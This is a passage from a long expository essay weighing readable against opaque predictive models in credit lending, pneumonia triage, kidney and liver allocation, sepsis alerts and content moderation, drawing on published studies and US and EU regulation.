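One team of researchers estimated this price using a large trade credit insurer's records on European companies with more than €1 million in assets. They trained their models on 76,089 credit exposures (sums that could be lost if a borrower defaults) from 2019 and tested them on an average of about 55,000 a year from 2020 to 2022. They compared traditional models, such as logistic regression, with opaque ones, such as XGBoost and a neural network. The researchers also tested two additive models, the EBM and GAMI-Net, which uses small neural networks to learn its curves. They left out terms for pairs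 of inputs to keep both additive models easy to read.

The models also had to meet the European Central Bank's requirements for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold. Such a model must sort borrowers who haven't defaulted into at least seven grades of risk. The random forest produced only four grades and two other models only five, so the team dropped all three, two of which were opaque and one inspectable.

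The team then simulated a lender that puts €100 into every loan whose grade is good enough. The borrower pays 3.25% for the risk-free rate, 0.75% for the lender's funding costs, a 0.5% commercial margin, and a premium p equal to the model's estimate of the risk of default. For each loan, as a percentage of the amount lent,

profit if repaid = p + 0.5%

loss on default = 45% × (100% + 3.25% + 0.75% + 0.5% + p)

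If the model estimates a 1% risk of default, the lender earns €1.50 when the company repays and loses about €47.50 when it defaults. The lender makes an average profit of about €1.01 if that estimate is right, but loses 46 cents on average if the true risk is 4%.

The best opaque model earned 15 to 20 basis points a year more than the best additive model. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on a loan book of €1 billion the difference is

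€1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = €1.5 million

€1,000,000,000 × 0.0020 = €2 million

That is €15 to €20 a year for every €10,000 lent. A lender that considered only traditional models such as logistic regression would give up about 25 to 30 basis points, or €2.5 million to €3 million. Switching to an additive model, which people can still read, would recover roughly €1 million of that. The cost also depends on how much risk the lender accepts. A very cautious lender turns down most applicants whichever model it uses, so the differences in return almost vanish.

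The 15 to 20 basis points may not be the price of explanation. The most profitable model, the neural network, was among the worst at ranking borrowers. XGBoost had the highest AUC, with the EBM close behind. The tree-based models were no more profitable than the additive ones, so without the neural network the measured cost would have been zero.

The simulation's design may account for part of the neural network's profit. Each model sets its own interest rates, and every borrower accepts them. A model that overestimates the risk of a safe company therefore earns more from it, whereas a real company might borrow elsewhere. Capping the premium for each grade reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also used only one dataset, and its test years fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. The estimate is a useful rough figure for one portfolio of company loans, but a mortgage lender would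 have to run the calculation on its own borrowers.

### What a better model does for applicants

A weaker model hurts applicants as well as the lender, because the lender refuses some people who would have repaid. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tried to measure this for the nonprofit FinRegLab. They used records from a national credit bureau, matched to the same people's bank account data, to predict who would default on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, first without the bank data and then with it. They simulated approval rates using a 3% risk cutoff, which a mainstream lender might use.

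| Model | Data | AUC | Applicants approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Credit bureau | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression | Credit bureau and bank accounts | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| XGBoost | Credit bureau | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| XGBoost | Credit bureau and bank accounts | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Changing both the model and the data raised the AUC by 0.0201. When the model was changed first, it added 0.0178 and the data added 0.0023. When the data were changed first, they added 0.0029 and the model added 0.0172. Averaging the two orders, as SHAP does, attributes about 87% of the gain to the model.

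XGBoost also approved at least 9% fewer of the people who later defaulted. Zhao and Cochran calculate that approving 4% more borrowers across the United States, at 2023 levels of lending, would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages. A lender with a weaker model would turn these borrowers away, even if it could clearly explain why.

But these figures only show how much worse logistic regression does than XGBoost, and on the Lending Club data an EBM beat both. If an additive model like the EBM did nearly as well as XGBoost on Zhao and Cochran's data, which they didn't test, most of the extra approvals wouldn't require an opaque model. Their XGBoost models also used many inputs, while some lenders deliberately use far fewer.

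The sample leans towards people with good credit scores and higher incomes. It includes few people with little or no credit history, who probably have the most to gain from the bank data. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One supported the work, and large banks have an interest in how regulators see these methods. Their support makes an independent replication desirable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the results.

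A second set of models shows why a lender shouldn't judge a model by AUC alone. Zhao and Cochran again added the bank data, but this time to a traditional credit score instead of full bureau records. XGBoost had a higher AUC than logistic regression (0.872 against 0.870). At the 3% cutoff, however, logistic regression approved 1.0 percentage point more applicants than the credit score alone, and XGBoost only 0.4 points more. At the looser cutoffs that subprime lenders use, even the XGBoost models with full bureau data raised approvals little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them, though they cut lending to eventual defaulters by more.

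The additive model that Rudin's team entered in FICO's 2018 contest is still the best-known evidence that an inspectable model can match opaque ones in lending. The data covered applicants for home equity lines of credit. The team sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as missed payments, scored each group separately and combined the scores into one estimate of risk. Researchers at IBM won the main prize with a short set of rules. FICO had already turned the raw credit files into meaningful quantities, and Rudin expects simple models to do well on such data. A lender with thousands of raw bank transactions per applicant would have to do that conversion itself.

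### Accuracy and unequal approvals

A more accurate model can also treat groups less equally. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) examines 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. A neural network had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.734 for logistic regression.

Alcarva also calculated the disparate-impact ratio, which here is the approval rate of an ethnic and socioeconomic minority divided by that of everyone else. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the minority with logistic regression and about 35% with the neural network. Neither model used ethnicity or other sensitive facts as inputs. Among people who would have repaid, logistic regression's approval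 rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the minority than for everyone else.

Some of that difference may reflect real differences in default risk. The French banking supervisor ACPR (2026) stresses that a disparity isn't necessarily discrimination, because calling it that requires a judgement about what is acceptable in the context. But a gap among people who would all have repaid is harder to defend.

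Alcarva then tried to correct the disparity. Reweighing gives some past applicants more weight in training, for instance members of the minority who repaid, so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and the training penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

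The corrected model with an AUC of 0.765 was therefore both more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression and more even in its approvals. This is good evidence against assuming that the simpler model is fairer, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan also warn against. It is weaker evidence for choosing an opaque model, because reweighing changes only the training data and a lender can use it with a points score or an additive model too. The useful comparison is between corrected versions of opaque and inspectable models.

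Zhao and Cochran found that their better models improved predictions for every racial and income group they examined. This doesn't contradict Alcarva, because a model can rank people more accurately within each group and still approve the groups at more unequal rates.

A lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to before it can correct a disparity. American lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications, so for other loans they have to estimate it. How much disparity the law allows is also unsettled. Federal regulators were amending the fair-lending rules in 2026, but National Mortgage Professional reports that New Jersey adopted explicit disparate-impact standards in 2025 that cover automated lending decisions, and that several other states have broad rules.

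### How lenders combine the two kinds of model

Most lenders have to choose between inspectable and opaque models for more than one task. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) draws on discussions among large American banks that build their own models. These banks began using machine learning to detect fraud decades ago, but have been slower to use it to approve loans, partly because of regulation. The difference also makes ethical sense, because a customer whose card payment is wrongly blocked can often fix the problem with a phone call, while someone refused a mortgage may lose the chance to buy a house. Publishing a fraud model's logic would also help criminals avoid detection.

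Lenders often use a credit score to approve or refuse applicants in clear cases. In FinRegLab's example, the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 700, refuses everyone below 600 and looks more closely at the rest. Lenders also apply fixed rules and human judgement, either of which can override the score. Someone who examines only the model may therefore miss the reason for a refusal.

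Some lenders use an opaque model for a second look at applications that a traditional scorecard has declined. The opaque model can approve these applicants but can't decline anyone the scorecard approved. This limits the damage a hidden fault can do, but gives up part of the opaque model's benefit. In the earlier invented example, the boosted trees would have declined applicant F, who defaulted. Under a second-look policy, they would not be applied to F, because the points score approved the application.

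Lenders also run opaque models as challengers. A challenger scores the same applications as the model in use but doesn't decide any of them, and the lender later compares the two. This lets the lender measure the performance gap on its own customers at little expense. If the challenger does better on particular applicants, the lender can look for the combination of inputs responsible and add it to the inspectable model. The comparison leaves out people who never got a loan.

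Another common precaution is a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. Suppose a few companies with very little debt happened to default in the training data. An unconstrained additive model might then show risk rising as debt falls, and a constraint would prevent this. The researchers who used the trade insurer's data constrained ten of their 35 curves without reducing AUC or profit.

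Constraints also work on boosted trees. If no single tree lowers an applicant's risk because of an extra missed payment, the sum of 500 trees can't either. The lender can guarantee this without reading the trees, so a constraint provides some of the assurance that inspection would. But it only rules out faults that someone anticipated, so a constrained model could still penalise everyone in one postcode.

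### Reasons for refusal in American law

American lenders must explain refusals whichever model they use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as FinRegLab summarises them, a lender that refuses credit or charges more for it must state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant's score was too low. Its official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

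The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and both suit a points score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each question with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Applicant C was refused under the invented points score, with three points for a missed payment, two for high credit use and minus one for an old account. If the averages for all ten applicants were 1.2 points for missed payments and 0.8 for credit use, C would be 1.8 points worse than average on the first and 1.2 worse on the second, so the lender would give the missed payment as the main reason.

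Suppose that the only applicant who just passed was D, and that all three of D's points were for a missed payment. Compared with D, C did no worse on missed payments and two points worse on credit use, so high credit use is the only reason to give. Even with a model that anyone can read, the reasons to give depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. But with a points score, C could check both calculations by hand.

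With boosted trees, the lender must estimate each input's contribution with SHAP or a similar method. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, a project with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, tested whether commercial and open-source tools for this gave lenders the information they need to write refusal notices, check for discrimination and manage the risk of errors in their models. FinRegLab concluded that such tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could make their use more consistent. This supports careful use of the tools, but it does not show that a lender can trust whatever reasons they produce. FinRegLab's 2026 framework discusses how lenders can check that a method is reliable for the model they use.

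JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also told lenders that their notices must meaningfully explain decisions made with AI, and that lenders remain responsible when they license a model from another company. New leadership at the bureau can withdraw or ignore this guidance, but the two acts and their regulations would still require lenders to give accurate reasons. An applicant could therefore sue a lender that dropped its explanations because the bureau had become less strict.

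The law thus makes an opaque model more expensive but doesn't forbid it. The lender has to choose an explanation method, test it and keep evidence that the reasons are accurate, whereas with a points score it can read the reasons off a table. The estimate of 15 to 20 basis points excludes these expenses because it compares only the returns on the loans. For a small lender, they could easily exceed the gain. On a loan book of €50 million, 20 basis points are worth €100,000 a year, which might not pay for one specialist.

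### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors add to these costs when they ask banks to test and document their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the main supervisor of national banks in the United States. In April 2026, together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, it replaced its guidance on managing models and withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, 2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance keeps the general principles for validating and challenging models but gives banks more freedom in how they apply them. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under the old guidance.

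This should at least reduce the paperwork for smaller banks that use opaque models. FinRegLab had found that uncertainty about what regulators expect was discouraging these banks in particular from using them. But smaller banks are also the least likely to have staff who could find a fault in such a model. Those that sell mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac also face rules on how lenders govern AI, which both companies introduced in 2026. Freddie Mac's rules cover monitoring, controls on bias and records that an auditor can check.

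The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a separate framework to help examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The OCC suggests judging a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple set of rules that can move money may be riskier than a complicated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC doesn't ask banks to prefer models that people can read. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one of many factors a bank may consider, and that the framework sets no enforceable standards.

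Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this leaves borrowers unprotected. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why its model refused someone. The group wants guaranteed explanations for all adverse credit decisions made with AI and independent audits of lending models.

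Part of this criticism targets the wrong document, because a footnote in the OCC framework explains that ordinary predictive models fall under the April guidance and that the framework applies more to systems that generate text or act by themselves. The law also already requires lenders to explain refusals. But the framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers, so it could have reminded examiners to check the reasons banks give. The demand for audits is stronger, because an applicant can't tell whether a plausible reason affected the decision, but an auditor with access to the model can test whether it did.

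### The European rules

European law gives people a right to ask how an automated decision about them was made. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. She asked how it had reached that result, and Dun & Bradstreet refused to explain fully, citing trade secrets.

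The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

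The ruling gives inspectable models only a modest advantage. A lender can't satisfy it by posting the equation for an additive model, and a lender with boosted trees can still change an applicant's data and report how the result changes. This helps people plan, which is one of the two things Vredenburgh thinks they are owed. But it may not reveal a fault in the model, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed. A lender with an inspectable model can more easily meet the other part of the ruling, because it knows which principles the model applied. A lender that relies on SHAP can only approximate those principles, and a court could ask how accurate the approximation is.

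The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. When a lender uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to a clear explanation from the lender of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an employee makes the final decision, while the data protection rules on fully automated decisions may not. A lender that buys a secret score from another company therefore needs enough information from that company to explain it.

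The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those that assess credit. The proposed delay covers obligations in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the right to an explanation is in a different chapter. Lenders therefore can't safely assume they have until the end of 2027 to prepare their explanations.

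## Medical triage and organ allocation

Lost accuracy can lead to deaths in a hospital, whereas a lender can measure it in euros. Hospital records can also mislead a model trained on them. Doctors give the most care to the patients who worry them most, so the records show how patients fared with that care, not how much danger they would have been in without it.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project team nevertheless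 judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

The reason came from another method in the project, which produced readable rules. Under one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. For example, 25% of asthmatics and 15% of other patients might die at home, while hospital care might cut these figures to 5% and 11%. A model that learns from hospital records is trained only on the 5% and the 11%, so following its predictions would send home the patients who most need to stay.

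The team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data. It knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but it couldn't tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, which might lead a network to rate them as low-risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

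Some later accounts, including *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), blame a black-box model for learning the asthma pattern. In Caruana's account, the readable models had learned it too, and it was in those models that people noticed it.

An ordinary test would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk predicted their outcomes correctly. Fixing the model would probably have lowered its AUC slightly while making it safer to use. One model can therefore outperform another on such records because it has learned a dangerous pattern.

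### How much accuracy the team gave up

The figures of 0.86 and 0.77 make the inspectable model look much weaker. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported matching results for 686 test patients, 79 of whom died, had a severe complication or went into intensive care for certain emergencies. The team trained each model on several different amounts of data.

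| Model | AUC, 1,200 training cases | AUC, 1,601 training cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Readable rules | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression did much worse with more data, which suggests that something went wrong in building that version. Cooper and colleagues suspect the problem was how they selected its inputs. The readable rules scored only 0.012 below the neural network, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few patients. The rule model had 35 rules using 22 inputs, while the neural network averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each. Using a readable model therefore accounted for only about 0.01 of the gap between logistic regression and the neural network, and the other 0.08 came from a poor logistic regression.

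On the project's larger dataset, the accuracy gap between models was small from the start. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The researchers used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to reliably show a difference between logistic regression and any of the other models.

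In 2015, Caruana's team returned to this larger dataset with an additive model that included ten terms for pairs of inputs. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. A 2017 AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the additive model as matching the accuracy of the best neural networks from the 1990s. On these data, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy, although this model came two decades after those networks.

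The additive model's 56 graphs revealed more faults. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since people with these conditions may get earlier and more aggressive treatment. The original project had readable models but hadn't recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain.

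An editor can set the asthma graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But zero is wrong, because it treats asthmatics as no more vulnerable than anyone else. A doctor has to estimate the right value, which is how much worse asthmatics would do at home, because the records don't contain it. Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining might not help, because the model could learn the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

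### The value of the rejected network

Choosing the weaker model may have had a drawback. In the 2005 test, the neural network would have sent 394 of the 686 patients home, while doctors sent home 280. Five patients in each group had one of the serious outcomes. Cooper and colleagues calculated that using the network in American emergency departments would reduce admissions by the equivalent of 16.6% of pneumonia patients and save $1.479 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

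That estimate assumes that patients the network would send home would have done as well there as they did in hospital. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The assumption fails for asthmatics in particular. The team acknowledged this and called the results preliminary.

The network might also have protected some patients. Doctors sent home 18 people whom it would have admitted, and three of them had a serious outcome. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they show why rejecting an accurate model isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

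A trial that sent patients home at random would have given the cleanest answer, but it would have been unethical because some of them would have been severely ill. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that some had the model's predictions and others didn't. London would ask for such a trial. But somebody would first have had to decide that the model was safe enough to try, and the asthma rule is a good reason to read the model before making that decision.

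### Deciding when a kidney should skip the queue

A recent study of donated kidneys describes a method meant to keep most decisions readable and refer the doubtful ones elsewhere. In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover from dead donors never reach a patient. The organisation handling a kidney must offer it to compatible patients in a set order, and the kidney deteriorates while hospitals turn it down. If the organisation thinks this will take too long, it can offer the kidney out of sequence to someone likely to accept it. That may save the kidney, but it passes over patients with a stronger claim.

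Pollack, Daillak and colleagues at MIT, Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard built a system to recommend when to deviate from the waiting-list order (*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026). It predicts whether any of the first 100 patients on the list will accept the kidney. Of the kidneys that patients eventually accepted, about 90% were taken by someone in that first 100. Of the kidneys still unplaced after those 100 patients, 58% were eventually discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys at the start of the process.

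The system weighs two possible mistakes. Keeping the usual order for a kidney that nobody accepts early has a cost of 1, and skipping the order for a kidney that someone would have accepted early has a cost of b. If p is the probability of early acceptance, then

expected cost of keeping the order = 1 − p

expected cost of skipping it = b × p

Keeping the order is at least as good as skipping it when 1 − p ≤ bp, which means p ≥ 1/(1 + b). The team mainly used b = 0.5, which treats a kidney left at risk as twice as bad as an unnecessary skip and gives a cutoff of 2/3. For a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance, keeping the order has an expected loss of 0.4 and skipping it has an expected loss of 0.3, so the system recommends skipping, even though the kidney would probably have been accepted early.

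The choice of b is a moral judgement about how much the queue matters. With b = 1, the cutoff falls to 1/2, and fewer kidneys leave the queue. Patients and doctors could argue about b without understanding the prediction model. An opaque model could also use the same rule. Pollack and colleagues leave how to choose b for later work.

### Acting only on strong evidence

The system uses two readable models. One is a decision tree, which sorts each kidney into a single group according to things like the donor's age and test results. The other is a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. For each group or rule, the team used a separate set of past kidneys to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the rate of early acceptance. With n kidneys, a share q of them accepted early, and z = 2.576, the interval is

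[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If patients accepted 50 of 100 similar kidneys early, the interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.62, entirely below 2/3, so the model recommends skipping the order. If they accepted 10 of 20, the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, which includes 2/3, so the model makes no recommendation. When a kidney matches several of the 80 rules, the model makes a recommendation only if those rules all give the same one.

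If both models recommend the same action, or only one makes a recommendation, the system follows that recommendation. If they disagree or neither makes one, it defers the case to a person. On 21,574 test kidneys, both models agreed on 17,121 and only one made a recommendation on another 3,060, so the system decided 93.5% of cases and deferred the remaining 1,393. No people reviewed the deferred cases in the test, so the team used XGBoost's decisions instead.

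### The performance gap in kidneys

The decision tree alone was correct for 78.8% of the test kidneys, the full random forest for 80.1% and XGBoost for 81.5%. XGBoost was correct for roughly 580 more kidneys than the tree and 300 more than the forest. The full forest isn't a readable model, so the fairer comparison is between XGBoost and the combined system, which was correct for 80.2%.

The combined system made about 290 more mistakes than XGBoost. In roughly 215 of these, it kept the usual order for a kidney that nobody accepted early. These are false positives in the study's terms, and their rate was 25.2% for the combined system and 22.3% for XGBoost. The other 70 or so were unnecessary skips. If each unnecessary skip counts as half a mistake, the average weighted error per kidney was 0.143 for the combined system, 9.1% higher than XGBoost's 0.131.

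Most of the tree's disadvantage came from the 3,060 kidneys on which only one model made a recommendation. The system was right 56.5% of the time when only the tree made one, compared with 65.8% for XGBoost. When both models agreed, the figures were 84.9% and 85.3%. Requiring both to agree would therefore remove much of the disadvantage but send more cases to reviewers.

| Policy | Settled by readable rules | Average cost | Discarded kidneys flagged |
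| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost decides everything | 0% | 0.131 | 2,079 |
| Both readable models must agree | 79.4% | 0.135 | 1,992 |
| One recommendation is enough | 93.5% | 0.143 | 1,920 |

The last column covers 2,738 test kidneys that were discarded even though a standard donor score put them below the level at which patients must give special written consent. Of these, the more readable policy missed 159 that XGBoost would have flagged, and the stricter one missed 87. A flagged kidney still needs a patient who wants it and a hospital that can use it in time, so the 159 missed kidneys can't be counted as 159 lost transplants. The system also doesn't recommend where to send a kidney.

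The comparison also depends on who reviews the deferred cases. If XGBoost actually decided them, 6.5% of the decisions would be opaque. If people decided them, the cost could be higher or lower than the table shows, and hospitals would need staff available at any hour to quickly review up to a fifth of all kidneys under the stricter policy.

Real performance may also be worse than the test results, because the team split donors between training and testing at random rather than by date. From 2016 to 2019, patients accepted 72% of kidneys early, but from 2023 to 2025 they accepted only 58% early. A system trained on past years and used in the next one would face such changes, which a random split hides.

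### What an audit of the rules found

Because the rules were readable, the team could check what the system had learned against medical research. The team asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to find relevant papers and compare them with 113 rules. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. All eight were rules for skipping the order, and six of them involved a high blood level of creatinine, which suggests that the donor's kidneys were injured.

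One of these rules covers kidneys with a good donor score but very high creatinine, from donors whose cause of death wasn't recorded as lack of oxygen. Between 16% and 53% of such kidneys are accepted early, so the system recommends offering them out of order. The agent cited studies in which injured kidneys lasted about as well as others after transplant, and suggested that hospitals had been too quick to refuse them.

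This shows that an audit is possible, but not that its conclusions are right. The team had told the agent to prioritize the creatinine rules and to be permissive about proposing reversals, so the fact that it found some is unsurprising. The agent also chose the papers and the criteria, and no doctors checked its results. The studies it cited have selection bias too, since they cover only injured kidneys that surgeons had judged good enough to transplant.

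The proposed reversals could also do harm. The system predicts whether hospitals will accept a kidney, not whether the transplant will succeed. Even if hospitals are wrong to refuse kidneys with high creatinine, the system is still correct to predict that they will refuse the next one. Keeping that kidney in the queue would lead to the same refusals. It is better to tell surgeons about the research, and to change the rule once they start accepting these kidneys.

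The asthma case called for the opposite response. The hospital needed to know what would happen to asthmatics without intensive care. Although the labels were accurate, they recorded outcomes with that care, so the model had to change. In both cases, people could find a suspicious pattern by reading the rule, but they had to know how doctors' past decisions had produced the data before they could tell what to do about it.

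Past decisions also determined which kidneys were in the data. The team left out 16,056 kidneys from donors whose records showed an attempt to skip the allocation order, because it wanted to study the normal process. Coordinators probably thought these kidneys were the hardest to place. Reading the rules would not reveal this exclusion, because it depends on how the team assembled the data.

### A secret sepsis model

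Hospitals have also widely used models before anyone outside the company that made them had tested them properly. Epic, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, supplied a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, but Epic kept the details secret, so hospitals couldn't inspect it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the study used, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

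A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found a problem like the one in the pneumonia data. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection. The model therefore did well mainly when it could use signs that doctors had begun to act, and a warning is least useful to them at that point.

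The researchers found both problems by testing the model, even though its workings were secret. Inspection might have helped hospitals notice inputs that depended on doctors' suspicions, but the hospitals' main mistake was to rely on the company's figures before checking them on their own patients.

### Britain's liver score

A public formula can also cause serious problems. Since 2018, Britain has used the Transplant Benefit Score to help decide who is offered a liver. It uses 28 facts about the patient and the donor to estimate how much of the next five years the patient would survive with the transplant and without it. The score is the difference, so the patient who is expected to gain the most time scores highest.

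Suppose a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old would each live one more year without a transplant. With a transplant, the 30-year-old would live 40 more years and the 60-year-old 15. The score credits both with a gain of four years, because it ignores everything after year five. The formula also predicts that older patients will die sooner without a transplant, so an older patient can outrank a younger one who is otherwise equally ill. Patients, families and doctors have protested that this makes it too hard for young people to get a liver.

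Attia and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, criticised another result, that having liver cancer could increase a patient's predicted survival without a transplant and so lower their priority. One likely explanation is that patients with cancer often join the waiting list while their livers still work fairly well, whereas others join because their livers are failing. As with asthma, a serious illness looks protective because of how doctors selected and treated the patients in the data.

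Britain adopted these features even though the score was readable, but readability let critics identify them and argue about each one. The five-year limit is a choice about whose future counts, and people can object to it even if every prediction is perfect, whereas the cancer result is a fault in the prediction. With an opaque score, critics could still have shown that young patients were waiting longer, but they would have found it harder to separate the two causes.

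### Emergency triage

A readable triage scale can still leave plenty of room for improvement. The usual one in American emergency departments is the Emergency Severity Index. A nurse uses it to place each patient in one of five levels, by asking whether they need immediate life-saving treatment and, if not, how urgent and complex their care is likely to be. In *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals and judged that nurses had put 3.3% of patients in a level that wasn't urgent enough and 28.9% in one that was too urgent.

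Language models can reproduce much of what nurses do with the scale. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the notes of 10,000 pairs of patients to whom nurses had assigned different levels. It picked the more urgent patient 89% of the time. On a sample of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a doctor scored 86%.

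These figures measure agreement with the nurses, so if a nurse put the wrong patient first, the model was marked down for choosing the right one. To show that the model is better than the nurses, researchers would have to compare its choices with what happened to the patients afterwards, such as who needed intensive care. But a patient whom a nurse treats as urgent may recover quickly because of the prompt treatment, and would then look like a mild case in the records.

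## Content moderation

Lenders and hospitals mostly work with tabular data, but platforms have to judge free text, images and video. For these, a model simple enough to read in full is far weaker than an opaque one. A platform can write keyword rules, train a classifier on labelled posts, or give a language model a written policy to apply.

Suppose a parent posts, "A man on the bus called my son a [slur]. Don't stay quiet when you hear that word." The platform's policy, like many others, allows people to quote a slur to condemn it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) draws on philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it to explain why software struggles with such posts. The man used the slur and the parent only mentions it, but the word looks the same in a post either way.

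### Keyword rules

Volunteers run Reddit's communities, and many rely on a program called AutoModerator, whose rules they write. A rule might tell it to hold any comment that contains a word on a list and to record "possible hate speech" as the reason. This rule would catch the parent's post, and a moderator could see exactly why. Fixing the rule is harder. If the moderator exempted slurs in quotation marks, the rule would still catch the parent's post, and abusers could evade it by adding quotation marks.

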